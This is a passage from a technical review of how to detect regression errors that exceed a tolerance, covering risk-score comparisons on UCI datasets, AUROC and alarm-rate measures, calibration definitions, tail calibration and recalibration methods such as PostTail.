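| Dataset | Cases | Share of bad predictions | Bad predictions per test set | Best plug-in AUROC | Best diversity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | 11,934 | 1.4% | about 17 | 93.9 (4.2) | 97.3 (1.8) |
| Power | 9,568 | 9.2% | about 88 | 71.4 (2.5) | 72.2 (2.5) |
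| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 2.2% | about 18 | 81.9 (3.7) | 81.7 (3.8) |
| Wine | 4,898 | 65.2% | about 319 | 86.0 (4.7) | 87.3 (3.8) |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 9.6% | about 10 | 81.1 (8.3) | 83.5 (8.3) |
| Energy | 768 | 25.8% | about 20 | 81.2 (5.5) | 82.0 (6.9) |
| Boston | 506 | 24.1% | about 12 | 77.1 (6.0) | 77.6 (6.7) |
| Yacht | 308 | 35.8% | about 11 | 94.1 (5.7) | 94.4 (5.7) |

The dataset affected AUROC far more than the type of detector did. The best diversity detector reached about 97 on naval (ship propulsion) but only 71 to 73 on power (power plant output). Across all 48 combinations of dataset, tolerance and type of error, the best diversity detector had a higher average AUROC than the best plug-in score in 39, tied in three and did worse in six. The average gain was about one point. The largest gains were 3.4 points for absolute error, on naval, and 3.7 for relative error, on Boston house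 prices. The largest loss was 2.2 points, on wine.

The Boston gain is weak evidence. With a relative tolerance of 20 percent, the average AUROC rose from 81.9 to 85.6, but the standard deviations over seeds were 11.9 and 8.2. Each test set had only 51 houses, about seven of them with bad predictions. With so few cases, the random choice of test houses can move an AUROC near 85 by about 9 points, by a standard approximation. Averaging over ten seeds reduces this noise, but less than ten fresh datasets would, because every split reuses the same 506 houses.

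The naval result is firmer because its spread is smaller. Both types of detector were also tested on the same splits, so the differences between them may be more stable than the separate standard deviations suggest. A small real advantage is likely, since the same type does better on most datasets. However, each comparison uses the best of several scores of each type, chosen by their test results, which a user would not have when choosing a score.

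### Where the learned function helped most

The diversity step improved some detectors much more than a comparison of only the best ones shows. On concrete at ε = 0.6, it raised the AUROC from 57.3 to 80.5 with quantile regression for D, but only from 81.5 to 81.9 with a conditional Gaussian. On Energy and Boston, it also helped quantile regression, though less than on concrete, and made almost no difference for the Gaussian.

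Ties are a likely explanation. Wherever the largest estimated quantile is below ε, the plug-in probability is exactly zero, and if many inputs get zero, the score can't rank them against each other. On concrete with a relative tolerance of 20 percent, catching 90 percent of the bad predictions with the plug-in score from quantile regression for D required flagging every good one on all ten seeds. This would happen if more than a tenth of the bad predictions shared the lowest score with many good ones. The diversity version required flagging 69 percent of the good ones.

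A learned h can give some weight to errors just below ε, and so give different scores to inputs whose plug-in estimates are all zero. A Gaussian error model always assigns some probability to errors beyond ε, so it doesn't produce these ties. If this explanation is right, much of the benefit of learning h comes from breaking ties that a Gaussian model would avoid.

Altieri and colleagues also tried conformalized quantile regression, which corrects an interval's average coverage by shifting its ends by the same amounts at every input. They searched for the coverage level at which the corrected interval filled f(x) ± ε and used one minus that level as the risk score.

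The correction improved the AUROC in only 52 percent of 144 comparisons. With quantile regression for D, it raised the AUROC on concrete from 59.2 to 76.1 at ε = 0.5, but lowered it on yacht from 89.2 to 76.4 at a relative tolerance of 15 percent. The corrected scores occasionally beat the diversity detectors. On energy at a relative tolerance of 3.5 percent, for example, the best corrected score reached 82.2 and the best diversity detector 81.9. These mixed results are not surprising, because an interval can have the right average coverage without ranking individual inputs better.

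### What the alarms would look like in use

The false-alarm rate at 90 percent detection is a more practical measure. On naval at ε = 0.2, it was 19 percent with the best plug-in score and 9 percent with the best diversity detector. On power at ε = 0.4, the corresponding rates were 74 and 67 percent.

Among 1,000 naval predictions, about 14 are bad. The diversity detector would catch about 13 of them and raise about 89 false alarms, so one alarm in eight would be correct. Among 1,000 power predictions, about 64 are bad, and the detector would catch 58 of them and raise about 627 false alarms, so one alarm in twelve would be correct. That is little better than checking power predictions at random, since one in sixteen is bad.

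*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) calls this kind of improvement over random checking "lift", and says that AUROC may overstate performance when errors are rare. The lift is about 9 on naval and 1.3 on power. On naval, the AUROC is 97, but there are still seven false alarms for every correct one because good predictions outnumber bad ones by about 70 to 1.

### Tests since 2024

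Newer tests suggest that the choice of risk signal can matter much more than the one-point average gain from diversity detectors. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) examines GEARS, a model that predicts how gene activity changes when researchers alter two genes at once. It compares nine risk signals for pairs of genes that GEARS hadn't seen together. One is the variance among several trained copies of the model. Another, "additive disagreement", is based on how far the prediction departs from the sum of the two single-gene effects.

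The variance identified the worst tenth of predictions with an AUROC of 78.2, and additive disagreement did so with 99.6. A general measure of distance from the training data was close to chance, because the training data covered both genes individually but not their combination. The size of the prediction was also a good signal, so part of the success may come from large effects having large absolute errors. A relative tolerance would partly remove this effect.

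Accuracy improved less than the nearly perfect AUROC might suggest. Withholding the riskiest 10 percent of predictions, as ranked by additive disagreement, reduced the mean absolute error by 12 percent, and withholding half reduced it by 38 percent. When the variance was used instead, the reductions were 1 and 17 percent. The 12 percent figure implies that the withheld tenth had only about twice the average error, which limits the benefit of detecting those predictions.

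*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) compares many scores for withholding inaccurate predictions and recommends total uncertainty, which combines noise in the outcome with uncertainty about the model. This makes sense here because an error above the tolerance counts the same whichever of the two caused it.

The choice of regressor also affects how well users can detect its errors. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (Janssen, Branca and Buck, 2026) compares four kinds of neural network that replace a slow solver for the chemistry of gas in space. A simulation could return to the solver whenever a network's prediction looked untrustworthy. The two fully connected designs had the smallest errors and the most reliable uncertainty estimates. The other two accumulated less error when a simulation repeatedly fed their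 predictions back in, so a developer may have to choose between slower error growth and more reliable uncertainty estimates.

None of these studies tested the diversity detectors, so the evidence for them is still the 2024 experiments.

### What each measure rewards

AUROC measures how often a score ranks a bad prediction above a good one. It weights every such pair equally, including pairs far down the list, among inputs that nobody would flag. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) uses the usual convention of counting a tie as half a correct pair. So if a fifth of the bad predictions score above zero and every other prediction ties at zero, the AUROC is only 60, even though every prediction scoring above zero is bad.

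The false-alarm rate at 90 percent detection is measured at a single alarm threshold, which makes it more relevant to someone who must catch 90 percent of bad predictions, but also noisier. With seven bad predictions in a test set, reaching 90 percent means catching all seven, so the lowest-ranked one determines the rate. On Boston with a 20 percent relative tolerance, the rate for the best plug-in score averaged 46 percent, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

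A risk-coverage curve shows how the error among the remaining predictions changes as the user withholds the riskiest ones. Coverage is the share that remains. In the running example at ε = 2, keeping only the cases like A gives a miss rate of 4.6 percent at one-third coverage. Adding the cases like B raises it to 17.7 percent, and keeping everything raises it to 22.4 percent. The area under the curve is the average miss rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A perfect ranking of these inputs gives an area of 12.5 percent, and a random ranking gives 22.4 percent.

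This area improves when the regressor is more accurate, as well as when the score ranks its errors better. A regressor with a 10 percent chance of missing at every input would have an area of 10 percent, better than the 12.5 percent above, even though its risk score couldn't identify which predictions were more likely to miss. The area is a fair way to compare scores for one regressor, but harder to interpret across regressors. *TabResFlow* (2025) is an exception, because it reports a better area for NGBoost, a method that predicts distributions, than for CatBoost, even though CatBoost's predictions were more accurate. The better area must therefore come from how NGBoost ranked its errors.

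The measure of error on the vertical axis also matters. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses R², calculated on the accepted predictions as one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes. If withholding risky cases reduces the mean squared error from 4 to 2 but also reduces the variance from 20 to 5, R² falls from 0.8 to 0.6 even though the accepted predictions are more accurate.

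The Brier loss, unlike these measures, depends on the probabilities themselves. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, explain what it rewards in terms of decisions. Let a false alarm cost c and a missed bad prediction cost 1 − c. The best policy is then to flag when the stated probability q exceeds c, so c plays the part of γ. Averaging the resulting cost over all values of c between 0 and 1, and doubling it, gives the Brier loss. For a good prediction with q = 0.3, the user raises a false alarm whenever c is below 0.3, and the total is

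∫ 2c dc from 0 to 0.3 = 0.3² = 0.09

The Brier loss therefore gives equal weight to users who consider a missed bad prediction far worse than a false alarm and to users with the opposite priorities. The first group is probably more common where safety matters, and would care mostly about accuracy at low probabilities. The log loss gives more weight than the Brier loss to users at both extremes.

Schneider and colleagues prove that ranking measures, including the area under a similar curve and a measure of error detection, don't correspond to any such average over costs. Changing one input's score changes a ranking measure by an amount that depends on every other input's score, whereas the cost of a false alarm doesn't depend on the other inputs. A model can therefore have a higher AUROC than another and still lead to worse decisions at a particular γ.

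They also checked how well each measure predicted which models would earn the most money for a wind-farm operator who bids in the electricity market only when the forecast is certain enough. On a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, the median agreement with profit was 0.07 for error detection and −0.16 for the log loss. Their own measures, which weight costs by how plausible they are, reached 0.16, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile included zero for these as well. The results are stronger evidence against choosing a model by a generic score than for using their measures instead.

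### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

AUROC, the false-alarm rate at fixed detection and the risk-coverage curve depend only on how p(x) ranks the predictions, so any increasing transformation of p(x), such as dividing every probability by ten, leaves them unchanged. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers, where any increasing function of the likelihood ratio is an optimal score for deciding which predictions to accept.

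For example, if a user read the squared score p(x)² as a probability and set γ at 20 percent, the alarm would never sound for A, B or C at ε = 2, although the tolerance is exceeded about 31 percent of the time at B and 32 percent at C. The squared score has an average Brier loss of 0.189. Predicting the overall miss rate of 22.4 percent for every input gives a lower loss, 0.174, even though a constant can't rank the inputs. The true probabilities give 0.158.

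Users have even less reason to read a learned diversity score as a probability. Its training objective gives good and bad cases equal total weight, however rare the bad ones are, and rewards separating the two groups rather than matching observed frequencies. The score can still be useful for flagging bad predictions if the user sets its threshold from results on held-out data, as Altieri and colleagues recommend. It can be read as the probability of an error above ε only if it is calibrated, meaning that its values match how often such errors occur.

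## When does a stated 20 percent mean 20 percent?

Users can check a stated 20 percent only against a group of predictions, and definitions of calibration differ mainly in which groups they cover. An error model can meet one definition and fail another, so calling it "calibrated" means little without naming the definition.

### Six conditions

Suppose an error model states a distribution function F̂(t | x) for the discrepancy D at each input. Its stated exceedance probability is q(x) = 1 − F̂(ε | x), which may differ from the true p(x). The PIT value, Z = F̂(D | X), is the percentile of the observed discrepancy in that distribution. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the conditions are:

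- Correct average exceedance rate: E[q(X)] = P(D > ε)
- Exceedance calibration: P(D > ε | q(X) = q) = q, for every stated probability q
- PIT calibration: P(Z ≤ c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1
- Threshold calibration: P(Z ≤ c | F̂(t | X) ≤ α) = c, for every c, t and α
- Distribution calibration: P(Z ≤ c | F̂(· | X) = G) = c, for every c and every distribution G that the model states
- Individual calibration: P(D ≤ t | X = x) = F̂(t | x), for every t and every input x

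Exceedance calibration requires the discrepancy to exceed the tolerance in 20 percent of the cases given a stated probability of 20 percent, and likewise for every other stated probability. PIT calibration requires a tenth of all discrepancies to fall in the lowest tenth of their stated distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, proposed a stricter version that requires the same even spread among the cases whose stated probability of D ≤ t is at most α, for any t and α. Distribution calibration requires an even spread among the cases that share a stated distribution.

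Individual calibration implies distribution calibration, because averaging over inputs with the same stated distribution keeps the percentiles evenly spread. Sahoo and colleagues prove that distribution calibration implies threshold calibration, which implies PIT calibration. Neither of these last two implications holds in reverse.

Threshold calibration also implies exceedance calibration at every tolerance. When F̂(ε | x) = 0.8, the stated exceedance probability is 20 percent, and threshold calibration makes Z uniform among such cases. If the stated distributions are continuous and strictly increasing, D exceeds ε exactly when Z exceeds 0.8, which happens in 20 percent of these cases. Averaging over all stated probabilities then shows that the average stated probability equals the overall exceedance rate.

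PIT calibration doesn't imply exceedance calibration, or even a correct average rate. Exceedance calibration at one tolerance doesn't imply PIT calibration, but exceedance calibration at every tolerance does under some technical conditions, as Gneiting and Resin (2021) prove in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. Their terms can confuse readers who move between papers. They call exceedance calibration at every tolerance "threshold calibration", the condition of Sahoo and colleagues "strong threshold calibration", and distribution calibration "auto-calibration".

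Most of these distinctions disappear for an error model that states only q, the probability that the error exceeds the tolerance. That number determines the model's whole stated distribution, so distribution calibration and exceedance calibration are the same. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that many other definitions also coincide for yes-or-no outcomes, though a correct average rate remains a weaker condition. For real-valued outcomes, it describes distribution calibration as very difficult, if not impossible, to check. Sahoo and colleagues give the practical reason that a flexible model rarely states exactly the same distribution twice.

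### Right on average and wrong at every input

In the running example with ε = 2, the true exceedance probabilities are 4.6 percent at input A and 31.7 percent at input C. Over an equal mix of the two inputs, they average 18.1 percent.

An error model that gives every input an 18.1 percent chance of exceeding the tolerance is exceedance-calibrated, because the error does exceed the tolerance in 18.1 percent of cases. Yet that probability is 13.6 percentage points too high at every A and 13.6 points too low at every C. Giving a full error distribution does not necessarily fix this. A model that gives every input the average of A's and C's error distributions meets every condition on the list except individual calibration.

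The constant model can still predict the total number of misses. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* defines probabilities as calibrated on a finite set of cases if they add up to the number of events, and notes that this gives how many events will occur but not which ones. For 1,000 predictions, the constant model correctly implies about 181 misses, which is enough for a user who loses the same amount from every miss. If a miss causes a loss of 1 unit at A and 10 at C, the model implies a total loss of about 1,000 units, while the real loss is about 1,600. To predict this loss, the user needs probabilities that are right on average within each group of cases where a miss causes the same loss.

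Suppose another model swaps the two probabilities, giving 31.7 percent to A and 4.6 percent to C. Its average is still 18.1 percent, so the average exceedance rate is correct, but the cases it puts at 31.7 percent exceed the tolerance only 4.6 percent of the time. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calls a correct average rate "global balance" and notes that a developer can enforce it on validation data by adjusting a single constant. The swapped model already has global balance, so this adjustment would not correct its probabilities for A and C.

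With an alarm threshold of γ = 20 percent, the swapped model flags every A and accepts every C. Out of 1,000 predictions, the user accepts 500 and expects about 23 of them to be misses, but about 159 are. Exceedance calibration prevents this on average, because it makes the miss rate among accepted predictions equal the average of their stated probabilities. The alarm can still be bad at finding misses. The constant model never sounds an alarm at this threshold, although its user correctly expects 181 misses among the 1,000 predictions.

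### What a flat PIT histogram can hide

Developers usually check PIT calibration with a histogram of the percentiles Z, which should be flat. The histogram can be flat even when the exceedance probabilities are badly wrong, as shown by an example adapted from *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose D is uniform between 1 and 2 at every input. The error model's stated distribution is uniform from 0 to 2 for a random half of the inputs and uniform from 1 to 3 for the rest. When the stated range is 0 to 2, the observed discrepancies all fall in its upper half, so Z is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. When the range is 1 to 3, they all fall in its lower half, so Z is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The histogram of Z over all inputs is therefore flat.

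At ε = 1.8, the true exceedance probability is 20 percent at every input. The model outputs 10 percent for half of the inputs and 60 percent for the rest, so even its average, 35 percent, is too high.

The two mistakes cancel in the histogram because it records percentiles, and the tolerance lies at a different percentile in each stated distribution. A discrepancy of 1.8 is the 90th percentile of the lower distribution and the 40th of the higher one. A flat histogram means that 10 percent of discrepancies exceed their own stated 90th percentile, which doesn't determine how many exceed 1.8. If the stated distribution were the same at every input, each percentile would correspond to one value of D, and a flat histogram would imply that the stated rate was correct on average at every tolerance.

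Allen and colleagues separate two questions that the histogram merges. For any extra amount s ≥ 0,

P(D > ε + s) = P(D > ε) × P(D > ε + s | D > ε)

The first factor, occurrence, is how often D crosses the tolerance, and the second, severity, is how far beyond it D goes when it does. To check occurrence, the analyst divides the number of observed exceedances by the sum of the stated exceedance probabilities. The ratio should be 1. Here there were 20 exceedances and the stated probabilities sum to 35, which gives a ratio of 0.57, so the model overstates the risk.

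To check severity, the analyst keeps only the exceedances and finds where each falls within the part of its stated distribution that lies above ε:

excess PIT = (F̂(D | x) − F̂(ε | x)) / (1 − F̂(ε | x))

Excess PIT values should also be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example, every exceedance lies between 1.8 and 2. This matches the upper part of the stated distribution where that distribution runs from 0 to 2. Where it runs from 1 to 3, the stated exceedances range from 1.8 to 3, and all the real ones fall in the lowest sixth of that range. Overall, 58 percent of these values are below one sixth, when only 17 percent should be.

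Either the occurrence ratio or the severity can be right while the other is wrong. If a model doubles the true probability of every discrepancy above ε, the severity is exactly right but the occurrence ratio is 0.5. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster whose average exceedance rate is correct at every threshold, but whose forecasts are unrelated to when large outcomes occur. When an outcome passes a high threshold, it tends to exceed it by much more than forecast.

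If the tolerance is fixed, only occurrence needs to be right. Severity also matters if the tolerance may later be loosened, or if a large miss does more harm than a small one. An occurrence ratio of 1 means only that the average rate is correct, which is also true of the swapped model. Calculating the ratio separately for cases with similar stated probabilities checks exceedance calibration.

Sahoo and colleagues consider a hospital that schedules a new patient when a current patient's predicted stay is short enough. A PIT-calibrated model underestimated the average loss from some scheduling rules and overestimated it for others. They prove that a model correctly predicts the average loss for every rule that compares a stated probability with a cutoff, whatever the losses from the two kinds of mistake, if and only if it is threshold calibrated. They also say that the theorem guarantees nothing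 about an individual decision.

### One tolerance, two moving thresholds

The absolute error D = |Y − f(x)| exceeds ε when the outcome Y is below f(x) − ε or above f(x) + ε. Both thresholds on Y move with the prediction, but the single threshold on D is fixed at ε. A relative tolerance is also a single fixed threshold on D if D is defined as the relative error.

Most results on threshold events assume a fixed threshold. In *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, for example, Shahroudi and Kull (2026) define occurrence and severity at one upper threshold that the user chooses in advance, and do not cover two-sided thresholds. Their definitions therefore apply to a stated distribution of D, but not directly to one of Y.

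A model of Y can be distribution-calibrated and still give wrong exceedance probabilities. Suppose Y has mean 0 for half of the inputs and mean 10 for the other half, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The regressor correctly predicts 0 or 10. The model of Y can't distinguish the halves, so it gives an equal mixture of the two clusters for every input. This mixture is distribution-calibrated, but it puts half of its probability in the wrong cluster. The stated probability that Y lies more than 2 from the prediction is therefore 52 percent, while the true probability is 4.6 percent.

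Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023) describe the same problem in *Parity Calibration*, where the event is that tomorrow's value will be lower than today's. In their example, outcomes are always negative on odd days and positive on even days, while the forecast is a standard Gaussian every day. The forecast is distribution-calibrated, but the value is certain to fall whenever the forecast implies more than a 50 percent chance of a fall, and certain to rise whenever it implies less. The threshold, today's value, contains information that the forecast doesn't use, as f(x) does in the regression example.

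Chung and colleagues treat the event itself as a yes-or-no outcome. A developer can do the same here by using the distribution of Y to calculate the probability that the error exceeds the tolerance, then comparing that probability with whether each observed error did. A check on Y alone would miss a mismatch between the two.

### Measuring exceedance calibration

The standard tool is a reliability diagram. The analyst groups fresh labeled cases into bins by stated probability. Each bin becomes a point, with the average stated probability q̄ₖ on the horizontal axis and the observed share of exceedances, ōₖ, on the vertical. Calibrated probabilities give points near the diagonal. Points above it mean the model understates the risk.

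The binned calibration error condenses the diagram into one number:

Σ (nₖ/n) × |ōₖ − q̄ₖ|

where nₖ is the number of cases in bin k and n is the total. With one bin for each of its two stated probabilities, the swapped model has an error of 27.2 percentage points.

The choice of bins can greatly change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Their alternative, CORP, chooses the bins from the data by fitting the non-decreasing curve closest to the outcomes, using the same isotonic regression as EasyUQ. For one forecasting system at Niamey, it grouped all forecasts from 17 to 38 percent together, and it rained on 12.5 percent of those days. CORP also draws a band around the diagonal that shows how far the curve could stray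 by chance if the probabilities were calibrated.

The assumption that observed rates rise with stated ones is usually reasonable, but it fails for the swapped model, where CORP would draw a flat line at 18.1 percent. The analyst would see that something is wrong because the line is clearly off the diagonal, but would not see that the ranking is backwards.

Bins can also hide errors, because opposite errors within a bin can cancel (*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, 2026). Suppose that in a bin from 0 to 10 percent, half of the cases have a stated probability of 1 percent and a true one of 9 percent, and the other half have a stated probability of 9 percent and a true one of 1 percent. The stated and true probabilities both average 5 percent, so the bin's point falls on the diagonal apart from sampling noise.

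Sampling noise pushes the measured error upward, because the formula counts chance deviations as miscalibration. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid bins by measuring how much correcting the stated probabilities would improve a suitable loss. They learn the correction on some of the test cases and measure the improvement on the rest. On average, this estimate is no higher than the true calibration error. A poorly learned correction makes it too low, so a small estimate from little data is weak evidence of good calibration.

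### Splitting the Brier loss

The Brier loss mixes calibration with how well the probabilities separate risky inputs from safe ones. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split it into three parts. Let c(q) be the true share of exceedances among cases with stated probability q. Then

E[(I − q)²] = E[(q − c)²] + E[(c − p)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

The first term on the right is miscalibration. The second is grouping loss, which arises when inputs with different risks receive the same stated probability. The third is the uncertainty that would remain even if every stated probability equaled the true p(x).

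| Error model for A and C | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Remaining uncertainty | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 18.1% everywhere | 0 | 0.018 | 0.130 | 0.148 |
| Swapped probabilities | 0.074 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.204 |

The swapped model has the worst loss but no grouping loss, because it still gives A and C different outputs. Exchanging those two outputs would make it perfect. No relabeling of outputs can help the constant model, because it gives every input the same output. A later correction of the probabilities can therefore repair a model like the swapped one, but not one like the constant model.

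On real data nobody knows p(x), so an analyst can't separate grouping loss from remaining uncertainty without a better model of the risk. The version that Dimitriadis and colleagues use needs only stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Here uncertainty is the loss from stating the overall exceedance rate for every case, and discrimination is how much lower the loss is when the model's recalibrated probabilities are stated instead. For A and C, uncertainty is 0.148. The true probabilities have a discrimination of 0.018, and the constant model has none. CORP recalibrates with a non-decreasing curve, so it would also give the swapped model a discrimination of zero, and a miscalibration of 0.055 instead of 0.074.

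Calculating the terms from ordinary bins introduces another error. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the binned terms add up to the Brier loss only if every case in a bin has the same stated probability. Otherwise, their sum can be higher or lower than the loss.

### When exceedances are rare

A bin of 50 cases with a correctly stated probability of 2 percent contains one exceedance on average, but the observed number varies widely:

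| Exceedances among 50 cases | Observed share | Chance if the true rate is 2% | Chance if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36% | 8% |
| 1 | 2% | 37% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 26% |
| 3 or more | 6% or more | 8% | 46% |

A bin's point can lie exactly on the diagonal and still be weak evidence that the stated probability is right. If the stated probability is 2 percent and one of 50 cases exceeds the tolerance, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.05 to 10.6 percent. Even if the true rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing at most one exceedance would be 28 percent. The analyst would need roughly 500 cases in the bin to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rate of 4 percent.

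The binned calibration error also becomes hard to interpret. If every bin were like this one, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected error of about 1.5 percentage points, while a model that always predicted a probability of zero would have an expected error of 2 points. This difference of about half a point is easy to overlook in a benchmark table.

Equal-width bins are a further problem when nearly all stated probabilities are below 10 percent. A diagram with ten such bins then has only one well-filled bin, which combines cases stated at 1 percent with cases stated at 9 percent. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid this, and logarithmic axes make the low end readable, but neither adds exceedances, so the observed rates remain noisy. Wider bins reduce the noise, but they allow more overestimates and underestimates to cancel within a bin.

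The Brier loss is no more sensitive. If the true rate is 2 percent everywhere, a model that states 2 percent has a loss of 0.0196, and one that states 4 percent, twice the real risk, has a loss only 0.0004 higher. The occurrence ratio shows this mistake more clearly, because it falls from 1 to 0.5. In 1,000 cases, a stated 4 percent implies 40 exceedances, but the analyst sees about 20, give or take 4 or 5. That gap is large enough to reject the model.

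Checking severity, the size of the misses, takes even more data. The check on occurrence uses all 1,000 cases, but only the 20 or so exceedances have an excess PIT value. As Shahroudi and Kull point out, a ten-bar histogram of 20 exceedances has about two in each bar. A sample large enough to test the overall exceedance rate may be far too small to test the rate within a bin or the severity.

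## How can miscalibrated probabilities be corrected?

Recalibration can correct an error model's probabilities without retraining the model. It uses labeled cases to learn how the predicted probabilities relate to how often errors exceed the tolerance, then adjusts each new probability. These cases must be new to both the regressor and the error model, since either may look too accurate on its own training data. For example, with 1,000 cases held out from the regressor's training, a developer might train the error model on 700 and keep 300 for recalibration.

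### From stated rates to observed rates

The simplest corrections use only the stated probability q. They learn a map

r(q) = P(D > ε | stated probability = q)

and replace every q with r(q). If the map is exact, this restores exceedance calibration at the tolerance ε, because all the cases that now share a value exceed ε at that rate. The methods differ in what shape they allow r to have.

The most rigid method adds a constant to the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Logistic calibration also multiplies the log-odds by a slope, and beta calibration splits them into two parts with separate slopes:

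log-odds of r(q) = c + a log q − b log(1 − q)

Setting a = b gives logistic calibration, and a = b = 1 with c = 0 leaves every probability unchanged. In one simulation, Shahroudi and Kull set c = 0.5 and a = b = 0.8 as the true relationship. The true probability is then 6.8 percent when the prediction is 2 percent, and 35.2 percent when the prediction is 20 percent. Logistic and beta calibration can both learn this relationship. A constant shift in log-odds that corrects the 20 percent prediction would raise the 2 percent prediction to only 4.3 percent.

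The extra slope b in beta calibration matters little when all the stated probabilities q are low. As q goes from 2 to 20 percent, −log(1 − q) rises only from 0.02 to 0.22, so cases in that range give almost no information about b.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the observed exceedance rate never falls as the predicted probability rises. This flexibility makes it less reliable in small samples. The method gives whole blocks of cases the same probability, and if the lowest block contains no exceedances, that probability is exactly zero. A block of 50 cases would contain no exceedances one time in twenty even if the true rate were 5.8 percent.

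All of these methods match the average exceedance rate on the data used to fit them, but they restore full exceedance calibration only if the true r has the shape they assume. Isotonic regression would not correct the swapped model, which gave input A's risk to C and C's to A. It would give both inputs 18.1 percent, and so would beta calibration, which Shahroudi and Kull restrict to slopes of zero or more. Logistic calibration with a negative slope would swap the two probabilities back and fully correct the model.

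### Recalibrating the whole distribution

A map for one tolerance leaves the rest of the error distribution unchanged. Global PIT recalibration corrects all of it with a single curve. The developer finds the percentile Z of each held-out discrepancy in its stated distribution and calculates H(u), the share of these percentiles that are at most u. The corrected distribution is

F̃(t | x) = H(F̂(t | x))

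This restores PIT calibration, apart from sampling error. It can also correct the probabilities at individual inputs when the error model makes the same kind of mistake everywhere. Suppose the model correctly assigns zero bias to A and C but halves the standard deviation of their noise. At ε = 2, it gives probabilities of 0.006 percent at A and 4.6 percent at C. The percentiles have the same distribution at both inputs, so one curve corrects these probabilities to 4.6 and 31.7 percent, and also corrects those for every other tolerance.

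When the mistakes differ between inputs, they can cancel in H. In the earlier example of a flat PIT histogram, the true exceedance probability was 20 percent everywhere, but the model assigned 10 percent to half of the inputs and 60 percent to the rest. A flat histogram means H(u) = u, so global recalibration changes nothing. A map from stated probabilities to observed rates would correct both values to 20 percent.

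### PostTail

Shahroudi and Kull propose PostTail, a method that combines a map for the exceedance probability with a curve for the errors beyond the tolerance. Developers can apply it to a stated distribution of D.

The map for occurrence, r, is a beta calibration fitted to all the recalibration cases. The map for severity, s, uses only the cases that exceeded ε. It is the distribution H of their excess PIT values, which are the percentiles of the exceedances within the stated upper tail, pulled slightly towards no correction:

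s(u) = 0.1u + 0.9H(u)

If p′ = r(1 − F̂(ε | x)) is the corrected exceedance probability, the new distribution is

F′(t) = (1 − p′) × F̂(t)/F̂(ε) for t ≤ ε

F′(t) = 1 − p′ + p′ × s((F̂(t) − F̂(ε))/(1 − F̂(ε))) for t > ε

Suppose the model gives a 10 percent chance that D exceeds 2 and a 5 percent chance that it exceeds 3, so 3 is the midpoint of the stated tail. On the recalibration data, D exceeds 2 in 15 percent of similar cases, and only 30 percent of all exceedances fall below the midpoint of their stated tail. Then p′ is 15 percent and s(0.5) is 0.32, so the probability that D exceeds 3 becomes 0.15 × (1 − 0.32), or 10.2 percent. Below the tolerance, PostTail rescales the distribution but keeps its shape.

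Only r affects the probability that the error exceeds ε itself, so a user with one fixed tolerance would get the same probability from beta calibration alone.

Shahroudi and Kull tested PostTail on eight UCI datasets with five random seeds each. The threshold was the 90th percentile of the training outcomes, so the test concerns high outcomes, not large regression errors. Their main measure combines occurrence and severity. For each u, it takes the gap between the number of exceedances whose excess PIT value is at most u and the number the model implies, then averages the gap over u. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for a neural network trained to minimize the CRPS.

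| Correction | Combined tail error | Gap in average exceedance rate | Severity error | PIT error, whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 1.3 | 14.1 | 4.8 |
| Global PIT | 16.5 | 1.3 | 13.1 | 3.5 |
| PostTail | 13.6 | 0.9 | 10.7 | 4.6 |

Each method did best on the property it targets. Across three ways of training the network, PostTail had a lower combined error than global PIT recalibration in 80 of 120 comparisons. It had the lower error in 29 of the 30 comparisons on the naval and protein datasets, which had the most or nearly the most exceedances to learn from, but in only 51 of the other 90.

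Much of the remaining 13.6 points is probably sampling noise. Four of the datasets had at most 12 exceedances in each test set, and yacht had only two or three. With ten exceedances, even perfectly calibrated predictions would have a severity error of about 10 points by chance. The test doesn't show whether exceedances given a 20 percent probability happen 20 percent of the time, because it measured occurrence only by the average rate. Shahroudi and Kull leave that check on real data to future work.

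Recalibration can also make predictions worse, especially when there are few exceedances to learn from. In simulations with already calibrated predictions and only about five exceedances, a version of PostTail without any pull towards the original distribution raised the combined error by 26 points. Shahroudi and Kull cut this increase to less than one point by giving the learned maps a weight of m/(m + 50), where m is the number of exceedances, so five exceedances get a weight of 9 percent and 200 get 80 percent. When the original predictions were moderately wrong, the weighted version reduced the error even with five exceedances, while the unweighted one slightly increased it. With about 200 exceedances and a large distortion, the unweighted version reduced the error most. They chose the constant 50 in advance and don't claim it is the best value.

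### Conformal predictive systems

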